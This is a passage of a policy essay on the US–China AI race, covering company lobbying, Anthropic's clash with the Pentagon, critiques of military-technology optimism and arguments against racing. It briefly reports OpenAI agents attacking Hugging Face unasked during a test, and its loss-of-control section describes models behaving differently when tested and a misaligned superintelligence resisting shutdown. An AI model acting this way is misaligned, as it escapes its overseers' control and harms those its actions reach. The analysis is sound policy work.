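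Google also wanted one set of federal rules and the freedom to train on public material. It differed from Anthropic on export controls, warning that badly designed ones would burden American cloud companies, including its own business. Meta, which let others download its models for free, argued that open American models were needed to beat Chinese ones and opposed restrictions on releasing them.

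Each company's idea of what would defeat China was close to what would help its own business. That doesn't make any of them wrong, since a sound policy can also be profitable. But if the threat from China can be used to argue for both tighter and looser export controls, it isn't enough to show which policy is right. Anthropic's requests were the closest to Aschenbrenner's argument because the company asked for security and testing as well as speed.

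OpenAI still said everyone should benefit from AGI, but it now treated American leadership as the way to get there. The change matters most for safety. Under the 2018 charter, OpenAI had reason to stop competing if a careful rival came close to AGI, but its 2025 argument treats a Chinese rival getting close as a reason to speed up.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A coalition of democracies is safe only if its member governments are, and in 2026 Anthropic quarrelled with the US government. In a January essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", Amodei wrote that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that he ruled out mass surveillance and mass propaganda against a government's own citizens. The law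 already limits domestic surveillance, but he thought AI could enable kinds of spying that lawmakers had never considered.

He was less absolute about fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets on their own, because they could help defend a democracy. His main fear was that too few people would have a "finger on the button". A general who wants to turn an army on civilians needs thousands of soldiers to obey, and some may refuse, whereas a handful of people could command an army of drones.

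Pete Hegseth's January memorandum required new AI contracts to permit "any lawful use", which ruled out suppliers' own limits on lawful uses. Anthropic refused to drop two such limits, on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In response, Hegseth labelled the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

Anthropic did not object to military work as such. It already had its Pentagon contract, and its partners had put its model, Claude, on classified networks. Mint's *Anthropic vs. China*, an opinion column from May, said the National Security Agency was almost certainly using the company's tools against Chinese hackers even during Anthropic's "weird fight" with the Pentagon.

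Other critics thought Anthropic's limits were too weak. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, argues that it makes little difference whether software orders a drone strike or a person approves one that software has recommended. An officer with an hour to examine the evidence can catch a mistake, but if the software proposes a hundred targets an hour, she has 36 seconds for each and may miss it. A company can also write limits into a contract and still be unable to see how the customer uses its product. Shultz reports that in June Amodei said he did not know whether Claude had played any part in a deadly strike on a school in Iran.

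The dispute exposed a gap in the original case for racing, which was mainly about keeping powerful AI away from dictators. Amodei had come to think that the tools needed to resist autocracies could also create tyranny at home. The Pentagon's position also has some merit, because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's management, and a military that depends on a supplier's permission could have its software restricted in the middle of a war. To address the danger at home, Amodei asked for new laws, perhaps even a constitutional amendment, to protect civil liberties.

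### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test without being asked to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

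Aschenbrenner had expected self-improving AI to produce the decisive lead. Amodei now wrote that developers should pursue it very carefully, "if at all". He did not propose to halt training. He wanted companies to take long enough over each advance to make their systems safe, and he set out three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
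2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because it raises legal problems.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

Amodei argues that China limits the second step, because democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead before projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party pull ahead. In his view, those projects would run the risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", and if they avoided them, China could dominate the democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible. According to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he asked Washington not to sell China powerful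 chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. He also wanted better security at the laboratories and a crackdown on unauthorised distillation, in which one company trains its model on the output of another's.

He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese laboratories about six or seven months behind. If democracies can slow down only by the length of this lead, they would gain between a quarter and a little over half of the time he hopes for. The rest would have to come from a longer lead or an agreement with China. The same article suggests his limit may be too strict, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models that they would probably slow down too.

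Qian raises a more practical problem in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. She asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could relax, and nobody had a clear answer. Without a number, any lead can seem too small. Officials could fully agree with Amodei's case for slowing down and still postpone slowing down each year.

The sentence about Chinese projects has another weak point. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) criticizes Amodei for worrying about AI escaping human control until he turns to China, and then assuming AI will obey whichever state owns it. That is not quite fair, because Amodei does say that Chinese developers might lose control. But he is more generous to the American companies, which is hard to justify given his own essay. The incident that alarmed him happened at OpenAI, and he says Anthropic had similar, less severe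 ones.

The heads of other laboratories mostly welcomed the essay. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, and promised to admit outside evaluators as Anthropic had. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, broadly supported it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed to a model his company had delayed over safety. TVN24's Polish report *Chiny wbrew trendowi. "Sianie strachu"* notes that Altman, Hassabis and Musk did not specifically address the demands about China. They therefore agreed most easily on the first step and left open how far a slowdown could go. Trump rejected the idea and said that "whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down*.

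China responded within two days. The commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan, and a foreign ministry spokesman said that spreading fear and confrontation would only disrupt global governance of AI. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, pointed out that Amodei admits a slowdown will eventually need China's cooperation while asking Washington to hold China back. *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that China Daily, a state newspaper, made a similar complaint but also called for the two countries to work together on risks that neither could manage alone.

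Beijing's public statements give no sign that pressure is bringing China closer to the kind of settlement that Aschenbrenner and Amodei described in 2024. They are poor evidence of what the government would accept in private, though, and one that meant to bargain later might well begin by complaining. Amodei mentions the Cold War talks on limiting strategic arms. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, thinks those talks suggest a better approach, in which both sides begin with what they stand to lose.

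Some Chinese engineers think it would be dangerous for Anthropic to reach the most powerful AI first, as Amodei thinks it would be for China. On 13 September Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote that he expected AI to match his own skills within a year. He kept working on it because he thought other companies would build it anyway, and because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share it. According to ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, he compared Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, and most commenters on his post agreed.

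## The case that defence planners expect too much of technology

Both arguments for racing start from a forecast about what AI will do for the country that gets it first. Sceptics reply that American defence planners have made many similar forecasts about new weapons and have usually expected too much too soon. Some argue that planners have strong reasons to believe good news, and others that war lacks much of what makes AI work well in business. They mainly dispute the first premise, that AI gives a large military advantage.

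### Why planners believe good news

Herbert Lin's *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* attributes optimism to psychological, cultural and organisational causes. Some of the psychological causes are predictable errors that come from mental shortcuts. People running weapons programmes rely on these shortcuts because they have limited time and attention and must weigh cost, speed, performance and risk with incomplete information. One such error is the planning fallacy, in which people estimate a project from its best case and ignore how similar projects turned out. Lin imagines a team that promises a $175 billion missile defence for the continental United States in three years, although earlier programmes ran billions over budget and some delivered nothing. Another error is confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that one is right. Supporters of an AI targeting system might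 treat its good benchmark scores as proof of reliability and its failures on unusual cases as anomalies.

Motivated reasoning, in which people demand stronger evidence for claims they dislike than for claims they like, is harder to notice because it looks like careful thought. Suppose a drone finds nine targets out of ten in clear weather and four out of ten in fog. A colonel who wants the drone may accept the first result at once and ask for more tests before drawing any conclusion from the second. Each decision is defensible, but together they hold the bad result to a higher standard. Lin thinks motivated reasoning also helps explain the fallacy of the last move, since people don't want to hear that a rival will soon counter an expensive new weapon.

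The biases are well known, but most of Lin's psychological examples describe what officials might do rather than showing that a bias made a particular programme fail. The same biases can also make people too pessimistic. Confirmation bias could have led an admiral devoted to battleships to dismiss the aircraft carrier. Lin does give one reason why the biases should usually produce optimism in weapons programmes. A programme rarely starts without some encouraging result, so the first evidence its managers see is nearly always good, and people who dislike uncertainty tend to hold on to their first conclusion.

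Military culture also encourages planners to expect too much of technology. American forces prize a "can-do" attitude, in which soldiers put the mission first and never accept defeat. That helps a unit under fire, but it can make an engineer who raises doubts look like a defeatist. The research organisation RAND studied the army's Future Combat System, a failed attempt in the early 2000s to link vehicles, robots, sensors and weapons in one network. It found a belief among managers that they had to stay positive to keep people motivated, and not dwell on problems. The Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's 1980s plan to shield the country from Soviet missiles, inspired similar confidence. Its director, General James Abrahamson, said, "we can do just about anything, technically, if we just decide to do it". Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger argued that the goal was so desirable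 that the country would find a way around any problem.

Americans also remember the Second World War partly as a victory for radar and the atomic bomb. Scholars dispute how far either one decided the outcome, especially the bomb, but Lin thinks the popular version encourages people to expect the next invention to be decisive too. The Gulf War, which made precision weapons famous, may have left a similar memory. Yet *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* (Barrett-Taylor and Wilde, 2025) reports that only 8 percent of American munitions in that war were precision ones. The share reached 68 percent in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The coalition therefore won the Gulf War, a celebrated high-technology victory, using mostly older munitions, although a small number of accurate bombs can do a great deal if they hit the right things.

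Organisational pressures can inflate expectations of a technology even when nobody misjudges it. Programme managers compete for money, and a programme that loses its funding early never gets the chance to prove itself, so they have good reason to be less than candid about its problems. The armed services compete in the same way. Lin repeats a military joke that Russia or China may be the navy's adversary, but its true enemy is the air force. Politicians also oversell weapons that would bring jobs to their districts. Researchers call this kind of deliberate overstatement strategic misrepresentation.

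David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from an SDI advisory panel, said people had told him they knew that nobody could build the system's software, but wanted the project to continue "because it might fund some good research". Motives are usually harder to see. In 1961 the army's head of research and development told Congress that no competent technical person he knew questioned any part of Nike Zeus, an early missile defence. The army opened a single site of a successor system in 1975 and closed it within months. The official may have been protecting a budget, or he may have believed what he said. Lin points out that outsiders can't tell which, and that the effect on policy may be the same.

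According to research that Lin cites, people under time pressure rely more on intuition and so make more of these errors. If that holds for decisions about AI, deadlines like the thirty-day ones in Pete Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum may increase the optimism that led officials to set them.

### A test inside Cyber Command

In *Bureaucracy and Cyber Coercion*, a study that Lin cites, Demarest, Jost and Schub (2024) measured the optimism of military officials directly. They ran a survey experiment inside US Cyber Command, the part of the military that conducts operations on computer networks. The researchers varied a detail of the question between respondents and compared the answers to see how views of cyber weapons differed from views of conventional ones. Their main interest was coercion, the use of threats or limited harm to make another state change its behaviour. They then repeated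 the study with members of the public.

The officials' assessments of cyber and conventional weapons showed no statistically significant difference, either for coercion or for battlefield effects. But the officials were more optimistic than the public about coercion by every means the study covered. Demarest and colleagues attribute this optimism to the organisation's culture rather than to technical expertise or a wish to promote the organisation's interests.

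Lin infers from the study that military culture makes officials optimistic about high-tech cyber weapons. The results support the role of culture, but give much less support to the role of technology. If enthusiasm for new technology were the cause, one would expect Cyber Command's staff to think more highly of cyber weapons than of bombs and missiles. Instead, they seem confident about military pressure in general. The results also count against the budget explanation, at least for this group, because officials defending cyber funding have a strong incentive to say that cyber weapons work better than the alternatives.

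The study covered one command and included no questions about AI, but it found that an estimate can depend more on who makes it than on the weapon being judged. A very favourable assessment of AI by the officials who will use it may therefore reflect the officials themselves more than the technology.

### What AI has in business and lacks in war

Even a planner with none of these biases could expect too much of military AI if she judged it by its commercial success. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Jon Lindsay (2023) explains why, using an economic argument he had developed with the economist Avi Goldfarb. A decision needs data, a prediction, a judgement about what matters, and an action. Machine learning makes the prediction easier. It can estimate the chance of rain, for example, but whether to carry an umbrella also depends on how much you mind getting wet and how much you dislike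 carrying one.

When one thing becomes cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable. If bread gets cheaper, people buy more butter and jam. Similarly, good data and clear judgement become more valuable when prediction becomes easier. A ride-hailing company has plenty of both, with standard maps, records of many earlier trips, and managers who agree that passengers should arrive quickly. Courts and regulators also keep the conditions it works in fairly stable.

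Good data is scarcer in war, because wars are rare, each differs from the last, and the enemy hides and lies. People on the same side also disagree about what they are fighting for and which targets are legitimate. Lindsay examines eight conditions that make a task suitable for machine learning, taken from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, and finds that war makes all of them harder to meet. They include having many recorded examples of the task, a clear measure of success, and no need to explain each decision in detail. The easiest to meet is tolerance for error, since armies make mistakes all the time, but that tolerance disappears in a hostage rescue or anything involving nuclear weapons.

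Another of the eight conditions is that what a system has learned should not change quickly. This is a problem for people who value AI mainly for its speed. If AI makes war faster, tactics will change faster too, and whatever the software learned from last month's fighting will go out of date sooner.

Lindsay uses Parnas's objections to SDI to show how hard the problem can be. The software had to tell Soviet warheads from decoys, but its designers could not know what either would look like, and the Soviet Union could change both during an attack. Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before a nuclear war. Ordinary military software becomes reliable because people repair it in use, and Parnas noted that programmers travelled to navy ships by helicopter to do so. A missile defence would have had to work the first time, because a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no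 time for such repairs. Parnas did not expect twenty years of research to change this, and Lindsay thinks twenty years was far too optimistic.

An enemy can also deliberately make the data less useful and the judgement harder. If an army trains its targeting software on tanks in open country, the enemy can park its tanks in villages, where the software will make more mistakes. Commanders must then also decide how many civilians they are willing to endanger to hit a tank, which training data can't settle. Lindsay expects enemies to seek out such situations, and he fears that automated armies will lead to longer wars with more civilian suffering. A state that sends only machines reveals little about how much it is willing to lose, so its enemy may try to find out by attacking civilians or prolonging the war.

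Lindsay accepts that automated sensors, armed drones and loitering munitions already work in some conditions. He expects AI to work best in the parts of military life that most resemble peacetime business, such as logistics, personnel, medicine and intelligence analysis. He also expects it to work well for censorship and surveillance, because a strong state can collect data on its own citizens and its officials may agree on what they are looking for. On this reasoning, AI could help Beijing control China's population more than it helps China or the United States win a naval battle.

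Software can also do exactly what its users ask without helping them win. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde distinguish efficiency (saving time and labour) from efficacy (achieving the aim of the war). They compare efficiency without efficacy to a Swiss watch that keeps time to a fraction of a second but runs three hours slow. In the Vietnam War, US forces scattered sensors through the jungles of Laos and used computers to find North Vietnamese supply lines. The project was expensive and at best mildly successful, and the North Vietnamese easily fooled the sensors. In Afghanistan, American forces attacked insurgents on an industrial scale but did not destroy the Taliban's ability to retake the country.

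Barrett-Taylor and Wilde are less convincing when they ask why precise targeting has not made Russia's defences in Ukraine collapse. Precise targeting can be well worth having without winning a war by itself, and Ukraine might have lost more territory without it. Their evidence is strong against the claim that faster targeting decides wars, but it does little to settle whether an army should want it.

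### What newer models change

Lindsay was writing about early versions of ChatGPT, and the general-purpose models of 2025 and 2026 have weakened parts of his argument. He described all the AI then attracting attention as narrow, automated prediction, and called AGI "still just science fiction". Few people would say that so bluntly now, when the heads of the leading laboratories are arguing about how to slow AI development.

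His point about data has weakened most for office work. A general model learns from an enormous range of text, images and code, and can then attempt many tasks for which nobody prepared examples. A staff officer can ask it to compare two supply plans for an operation that has never happened. In 2023 it was natural to assume that an organisation would have to collect thousands of examples of a task and train a system on them. The point still holds for a new type of decoy, because no general model has learned to recognise a decoy that nobody has photographed.

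Another of the eight conditions was that a task should not require long chains of reasoning that draw on varied background knowledge. AI agents now carry out long series of steps with little supervision. The swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 had to plan and adapt in a setting far messier than a board game. Planners can no longer assume that military work is safe from automation just because it takes many steps.

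The boundary between prediction and judgement has blurred too. A model given your messages might correctly infer that you hate getting wet and recommend taking an umbrella. Given a general's past orders, it could likewise predict which of two plans she would prefer. But if the general and the president disagree about how many casualties to accept to take a hill, predicting what each will say doesn't settle the disagreement. Machines may take over more of the work of judgement, while people keep the authority to decide between competing aims.

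The Hugging Face attack also supports Lindsay's argument, because nobody had asked the agents to carry it out. Their skill made it more important for people to specify what they wanted and to check what the agents were doing. The newer models don't remove the other obstacles he describes. Enemies still deceive, big wars are still rare, and nobody can rehearse one under fully realistic conditions.

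Another problem is that Lindsay defines prediction broadly enough to include writing text and computer code, since a model produces both by statistical means. With a definition that broad, calling AI a prediction machine no longer helps a planner work out what AI can't do. His argument is also much stronger against the promises made for military software than against Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast of superintelligence, because he dismisses the possibility of superintelligence without trying to refute it.

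### Suchman on the official case

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thinks the official case for military AI rests on claims its supporters never examine. In the 1980s she helped organise computer professionals against automating the command of nuclear weapons. In March 2021, weeks after the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence published its final report, her *Six Unexamined Premises Regarding Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (Suchman, 2021) listed six assumptions behind the report. The right-hand column below gives this reference's own matching of each assumption to the premises of the case for racing.

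| Assumption in the commission's report | Suchman's objection | Premise it challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Security comes from military advantage, which comes from dominance in AI | The promised benefits are wishful, and there are other routes to security, such as diplomacy | AI gives a large advantage; moving faster is safer |
| The commission is independent | Its members come from technology companies, defence and intelligence agencies, and universities with military funding | None directly, but it is a reason to check the commission's claims on all of them |
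| AI is one coherent and new field | "AI" is a convenient name for a collection of statistical techniques | AI gives a large advantage |
| The United States is in an arms race with China that it cannot escape | By taking the race for granted, the commission helps to create it | China is trying to get there first; moving faster is safer |
| Any danger or weakness in AI is a reason to invest more | More money can't solve every problem | AI gives a large advantage |
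| Autonomous weapons are inevitable and in America's interest | The promised accuracy lacks evidence, and the law and morality of such weapons are still in dispute | AI gives a large advantage; moving faster is safer |

Her fifth objection is perhaps the most useful. It describes a belief that no evidence can change, because its holders treat an AI system's success as a reason to buy more of it and its failure as a reason to fund more research. In an interview published as *AI and National Security* (Hendrix, 2021), she gave an example of a failure that more money might not fix. People can easily sort pictures of cats and dogs because they agree on what cats and dogs are, but they often disagree about who is a combatant, especially in a war against insurgents who live among civilians. More labelled pictures would only repeat the disagreement. She also distinguishes how precisely a weapon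 hits its target from how precisely someone chose that target, and better guidance improves only the first.

Suchman told Hendrix that the speed argument for autonomous weapons is circular. The commission warned that AI would cut the time for decisions from minutes to seconds, and concluded that the country needed more automation to keep up. Suchman sees the same warning as a reason to negotiate limits that slow everyone down. Her proposal answers the claim that faster weapons are inevitable, but it doesn't help a ship's crew facing a swarm of missiles before an agreement exists.

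Critics who accuse the commissioners of self-interest are right that they had ties to companies that stood to gain. But people who understand a technology often work for the organisations that make it, and a biased adviser can still be right. Academic critics and universities have interests too. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) examine the Pentagon's calls for grant proposals from 2007 to 2023, focusing on those aimed at AI researchers, and treat the funding as a way of enlisting academics in military work. If so many experts depend on the same source of money, officials may struggle to find a disinterested opinion.

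Suchman is also a little unfair to the commission. It recommended talks with rivals about the effect of AI on a crisis, though she writes that it did not discuss how to de-escalate the competition. It also asked for better testing, so it did not treat money as the only answer to unreliable systems. Her claim that talk of an arms race helps to cause one is plausible, but China might keep advancing even if Americans stopped talking about one. None of her objections deals directly with how long an American lead would last.

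### The case for some optimism

Supporters of new technology can reply that nothing gets built without some optimism, and Lin agrees. He cites the political scientist Dominic Johnson, who found that overconfidence can help in war and international politics because it makes people ambitious and keeps them going after setbacks. One study of chief executives found that overconfident ones made better use of opportunities to innovate, but another found that overconfidence distorted their investments. Lin suggests that confidence helps as long as people still respond to bad results.

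The other reply comes from Amara's law, which says that people expect too much of a technology at first and too little later. Lin explains why this might happen. Early forecasts concentrate on the obvious uses, many of which disappoint because the supporting equipment isn't ready. Later, people fix the problems and find indirect uses that nobody had foreseen. GPS followed this course, and the US military now relies on it so heavily that it worries about the dependence. Anyone who judged GPS by its performance in 1991 would have badly underestimated it, and critics who judge military AI by its early failures could be making the same mistake.

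GPS is a favourable example, though, because we already know it succeeded. Lin remarks that people hear little today about innovations that turned out not to be worth the trouble. Amara's law fits the technologies that survived, but a planner can't use it to predict whether an awkward prototype will succeed like GPS or fail like the rail gun.

Amara's law also gives less support to racing than it first appears to. Auditors criticised GPS in 1977, its receivers were still awkward in 1991, and the system became indispensable only later. If military AI develops at a similar pace, a lead of a year or two now may matter little, because rivals will have plenty of time to catch up. Supporters of racing therefore have to argue that AI will be an exception and that its largest effects will come soon. Amara's law can't support that argument, but they may still be right, since AI, unlike GPS, can now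 help to build its successors.

A country can even be right that a technology will matter and still be worse off for investing in it. In the Second World War, Germany built the first jet fighter to fly in combat, the Me-262, and the V-2 ballistic missile. Jets and missiles later transformed warfare, but these weapons were expensive, difficult to make and late. Lin says their benefits did not make up for the loss of conventional forces that Germany could have kept with the same resources. He also cites the scholar Kendrick Kuo, who argues that innovation is riskiest when a country has promised to defend more than it can afford, because its leaders are then tempted by anything that seems to offer more power for less money. The United States has often had more defence commitments than it could afford.

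Lin therefore wants to keep the optimism but check it more often. He would have programme managers state how long a technology should take to prove itself, commission independent reviews from the start, and release money in stages as the technology matures. He would also let troops try out many cheap systems locally, and estimates that such work receives under 1 percent of a $384.3 billion budget for procurement and research. Hegseth's memorandum includes a similar plan to send combat units to experiment alongside developers. But Lin wants independent reviewers who can stop a weak programme before it grows, whereas Hegseth created a board to waive requirements that might slow a programme down.

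## The case against treating AI as a race

Critics of an AI race between the United States and China make two arguments that people often confuse. The first is that "race" describes the competition badly, because AI is not a weapon and there is no finish line. In the second, they accept that AI may become overwhelmingly powerful and conclude that hurrying to build it would defeat the purpose.

The argument that AI competition has no finish line and the argument that racing could provoke a war with China start from opposite forecasts. China has little reason to start a war over an American lead that brings only modest gains, while a lead worth a war would be something like a finish line. A critic can still use both arguments by saying that racing is pointless if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology and dangerous if it doesn't. But that leaves out the case in between, where AI gives a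 large advantage that rivals can survive, and most of the Pentagon's reasons for hurrying concern that case.

### What counts as an arms race

Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, is now at the Center for a New American Security. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he tested the phrase "AI arms race" against Michael Wallace's 1979 definition. That definition requires two or more countries of roughly comparable strength whose foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other. Their military spending must grow abnormally fast at the same time, and the cause must be the rivalry itself rather than domestic politics. Military spending has historically grown by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows by more than 10 percent, and sometimes by 20 or 25. Britain and Germany had such a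 race in warships before the First World War, as the United States and the Soviet Union later did in nuclear weapons.

Scharre thinks the United States and China arguably meet the conditions about strength and interdependence, but fail the one about spending. Bloomberg Government, a research service, counted $5 billion of AI research and development in the US defence budget for 2020, about 0.7 percent of the total. The count is rough because AI is part of many programmes, but only a very large error would change the conclusion. Raising the growth of a $700 billion budget from 5 percent to 10 percent would take an extra $35 billion in a single year, seven times what Bloomberg found.

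In October 2025 Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours that AI took about 1 percent of the defence budget, an estimate that again relied on Bloomberg's work, then a couple of years old. "That's not even a priority," he said. Judging by spending, he thought the department's real priority was the Joint Strike Fighter, a combat aircraft.

The estimate is too old to describe the Pentagon after Pete Hegseth's "AI-first" order of January 2026, and Scharre said the department had no good figure. A small share of the budget can also be growing very fast. Most AI investment is private, and Scharre argued in 2021 that counting it would weaken the case for calling AI an arms race, since little of that money goes into weapons. His argument was more convincing before Hegseth ordered the rapid use of new commercial models. When soldiers use the same models as office workers, a company's spending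 on its next model also adds to military strength. This spending still isn't an arms race in Wallace's sense, because governments aren't driving up their military budgets to pay for it.

Scharre also objects that AI is a general-purpose technology, and most of its benefits may come from uses outside the military. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that scholars tend not to classify AI competition as a whole as an arms race, mainly for the same reason, though some think it could include an arms race in military AI.

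Scharre thinks "security dilemma" describes the competition better than "race", but he still worries about its dangers, especially speed. Robert Work, the former deputy defence secretary, once asked what the United States would do if its rivals let machines make decisions, and the machines decided faster, even if badly. Each side might automate more to keep up, and end with no advantage and less ability to stop a war. An exchange can pause trading when automated trading makes share prices jump too violently, but nobody has the authority to halt two armies in the same way.

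He also expects people who believe they are in a race to skip tests. During development of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, engineers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. That problem later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The example shows the danger of rushing, but the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, so a military can skip tests even when it isn't racing a foreign rival.

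### A competition with no finish line

The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, object to the word "race." The space race had a clear end, when Americans put a flag on the moon. They see no such moment in AI, where each side will keep improving its systems and copying the other's. To win permanently, the United States would have to conquer China, destroy its ability to do AI research, or frighten it into lasting submission. Arbel and Tokson write that if officials mean to do any of these things, they should tell the public.

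Arbel and Tokson think the leader's speed can help the follower. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that worked through problems at length before answering. The company kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. Four months later DeepSeek released a model of the same kind. Arbel and Tokson accept that some leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories and on skills that engineers learn by practice, which are much harder to copy than an idea. They also accept that AI able to improve itself might give a lasting lead, but they expect shortages of hardware and electricity to slow that improvement.

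Arbel and Tokson want the United States to lead, but they object that officials treat leading as worth any sacrifice, when they would weigh the benefits and drawbacks of a new drug or car. They quote Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, who warned that if America falls behind China on AI, "we will fall behind everywhere". Someone who believes that has little reason to examine the drawbacks of any particular measure.

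A supporter of racing can reply that a country can lose a competition that has no finish line, as China did in the industrial revolution. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* contains some of the best evidence for this. In 1790 China produced roughly a third of the world's manufactured goods and Europe about a quarter. By 1900 China produced 6 percent and Europe 62 percent, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 percent of the world's land.

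The example of Europe's rise supports patience at least as much as haste, though. That rise took a century and depended on using machines throughout the economy, so a few months' lead with a better steam engine would not have produced it. Scharre made much the same point to 80,000 Hours as supporters of fast adoption make. He said the US military is five or ten years behind the laboratories, so the labs' lead of up to a year over China means nothing, and the real contest is an "adoption competition".

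Some experienced officials accept that the competition has no end but still want to compete hard. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Joe Biden, told the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, that a major concern was China dominating the global "AI stack", the layers of technology from chips to finished products. That could happen gradually, one foreign customer at a time. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, calls competition a "chronic condition" of relations with China that no grand bargain can cure, according to the summary of an interview that 80,000 Hours republished. He wants the two countries to "compete like hell" with enough guardrails to prevent a conflict. Sullivan and the two law professors may disagree more about what to call the competition than about what to do. Both positions allow for leading and for safeguards, and they differ mainly over how much of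 one to give up for the other.

Arbel and Tokson's claim that the benefits of leading are small does not extend to superintelligence. They grant that its strategic advantages could be enormous, but argue that it would be reckless to build such a system before anyone knows how to control it.

### How racing could defeat its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make the fullest version of that argument by reasoning from the racers' own assumptions. They assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. They don't defend either assumption, but say that anyone who wants to race must accept both.

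The advantage would be decisive only if superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent. China and Russia would then see an American project as a threat to their existence, and might attack it before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States could avoid this risk, and find a problem with each.

- China doesn't realise what superintelligence could do. In that case, it isn't racing and the United States has no need to.
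- The United States keeps its project secret. But the project would need vast data centres, a great deal of electricity and many researchers, all of which spies and satellites can watch.
- China thinks it has a good chance of winning, so it prefers competing to attacking. In that case, the race is very close, and the United States has no spare time for safety.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan is to spend part of a long American lead on safety, but a long lead would give China a reason to attack. Better security doesn't solve this problem. It could stop Chinese spies from stealing the research and helping China keep up, but China would then have one less alternative to force.

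This reasoning treats each government as a single mind that either understands superintelligence or doesn't. In a real government, some officials would be alarmed and others would think the idea absurd. China might worry enough to spend heavily on AI but not enough to risk a nuclear war, in which case the United States could race without being attacked.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung say that a race could end with China overtaking the United States, with a war, or with people losing control of AI.

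The risk of being overtaken counts against racing only if China isn't yet racing and American pressure might persuade it to start. Otherwise, it seems like a reason to race harder. Rendall and colleagues think both conditions hold, so this part of their case depends on the evidence about Chinese aims.

They are less certain about war than Katzke and Futerman are. They think politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over computer research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

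They also describe how a race could lead to war without anyone planning an attack on a laboratory. Nobody can count AI systems as they count missiles, so two governments could each believe they were stronger. One of them might not know that hackers had disabled its weapons. A weaker nuclear state might let software decide when to launch, as the Soviet "dead hand" system did in part. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. If he is right, winning the race would bring less advantage than the competing governments hope. But a government that feared losing its deterrent might still be quick to fire in a crisis, even if the fear was unfounded.

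The danger of losing control comes from the way developers train AI. They reward a system for doing what they want but mostly don't know why it does so, and a system with quite different aims might earn the same rewards. Testing may not reveal this, because the newest models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently. A superintelligent system with the wrong aims would have good reason to stop people from switching it off. Rendall and colleagues don't treat this outcome as certain. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043.

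A race increases the danger of losing control of AI because it leaves less time and money for research on control and makes rivals reluctant to share what they learn. The least careful developer could then decide the outcome for everyone. Katzke and Futerman add that AI can be decisive only if it improves too fast for rivals to catch up. Researchers would have to control it while it was improving that fast, with almost no time to check whether their methods still worked. However likely disaster is overall, the risk is therefore greater in the future that racers expect than in a slower one.

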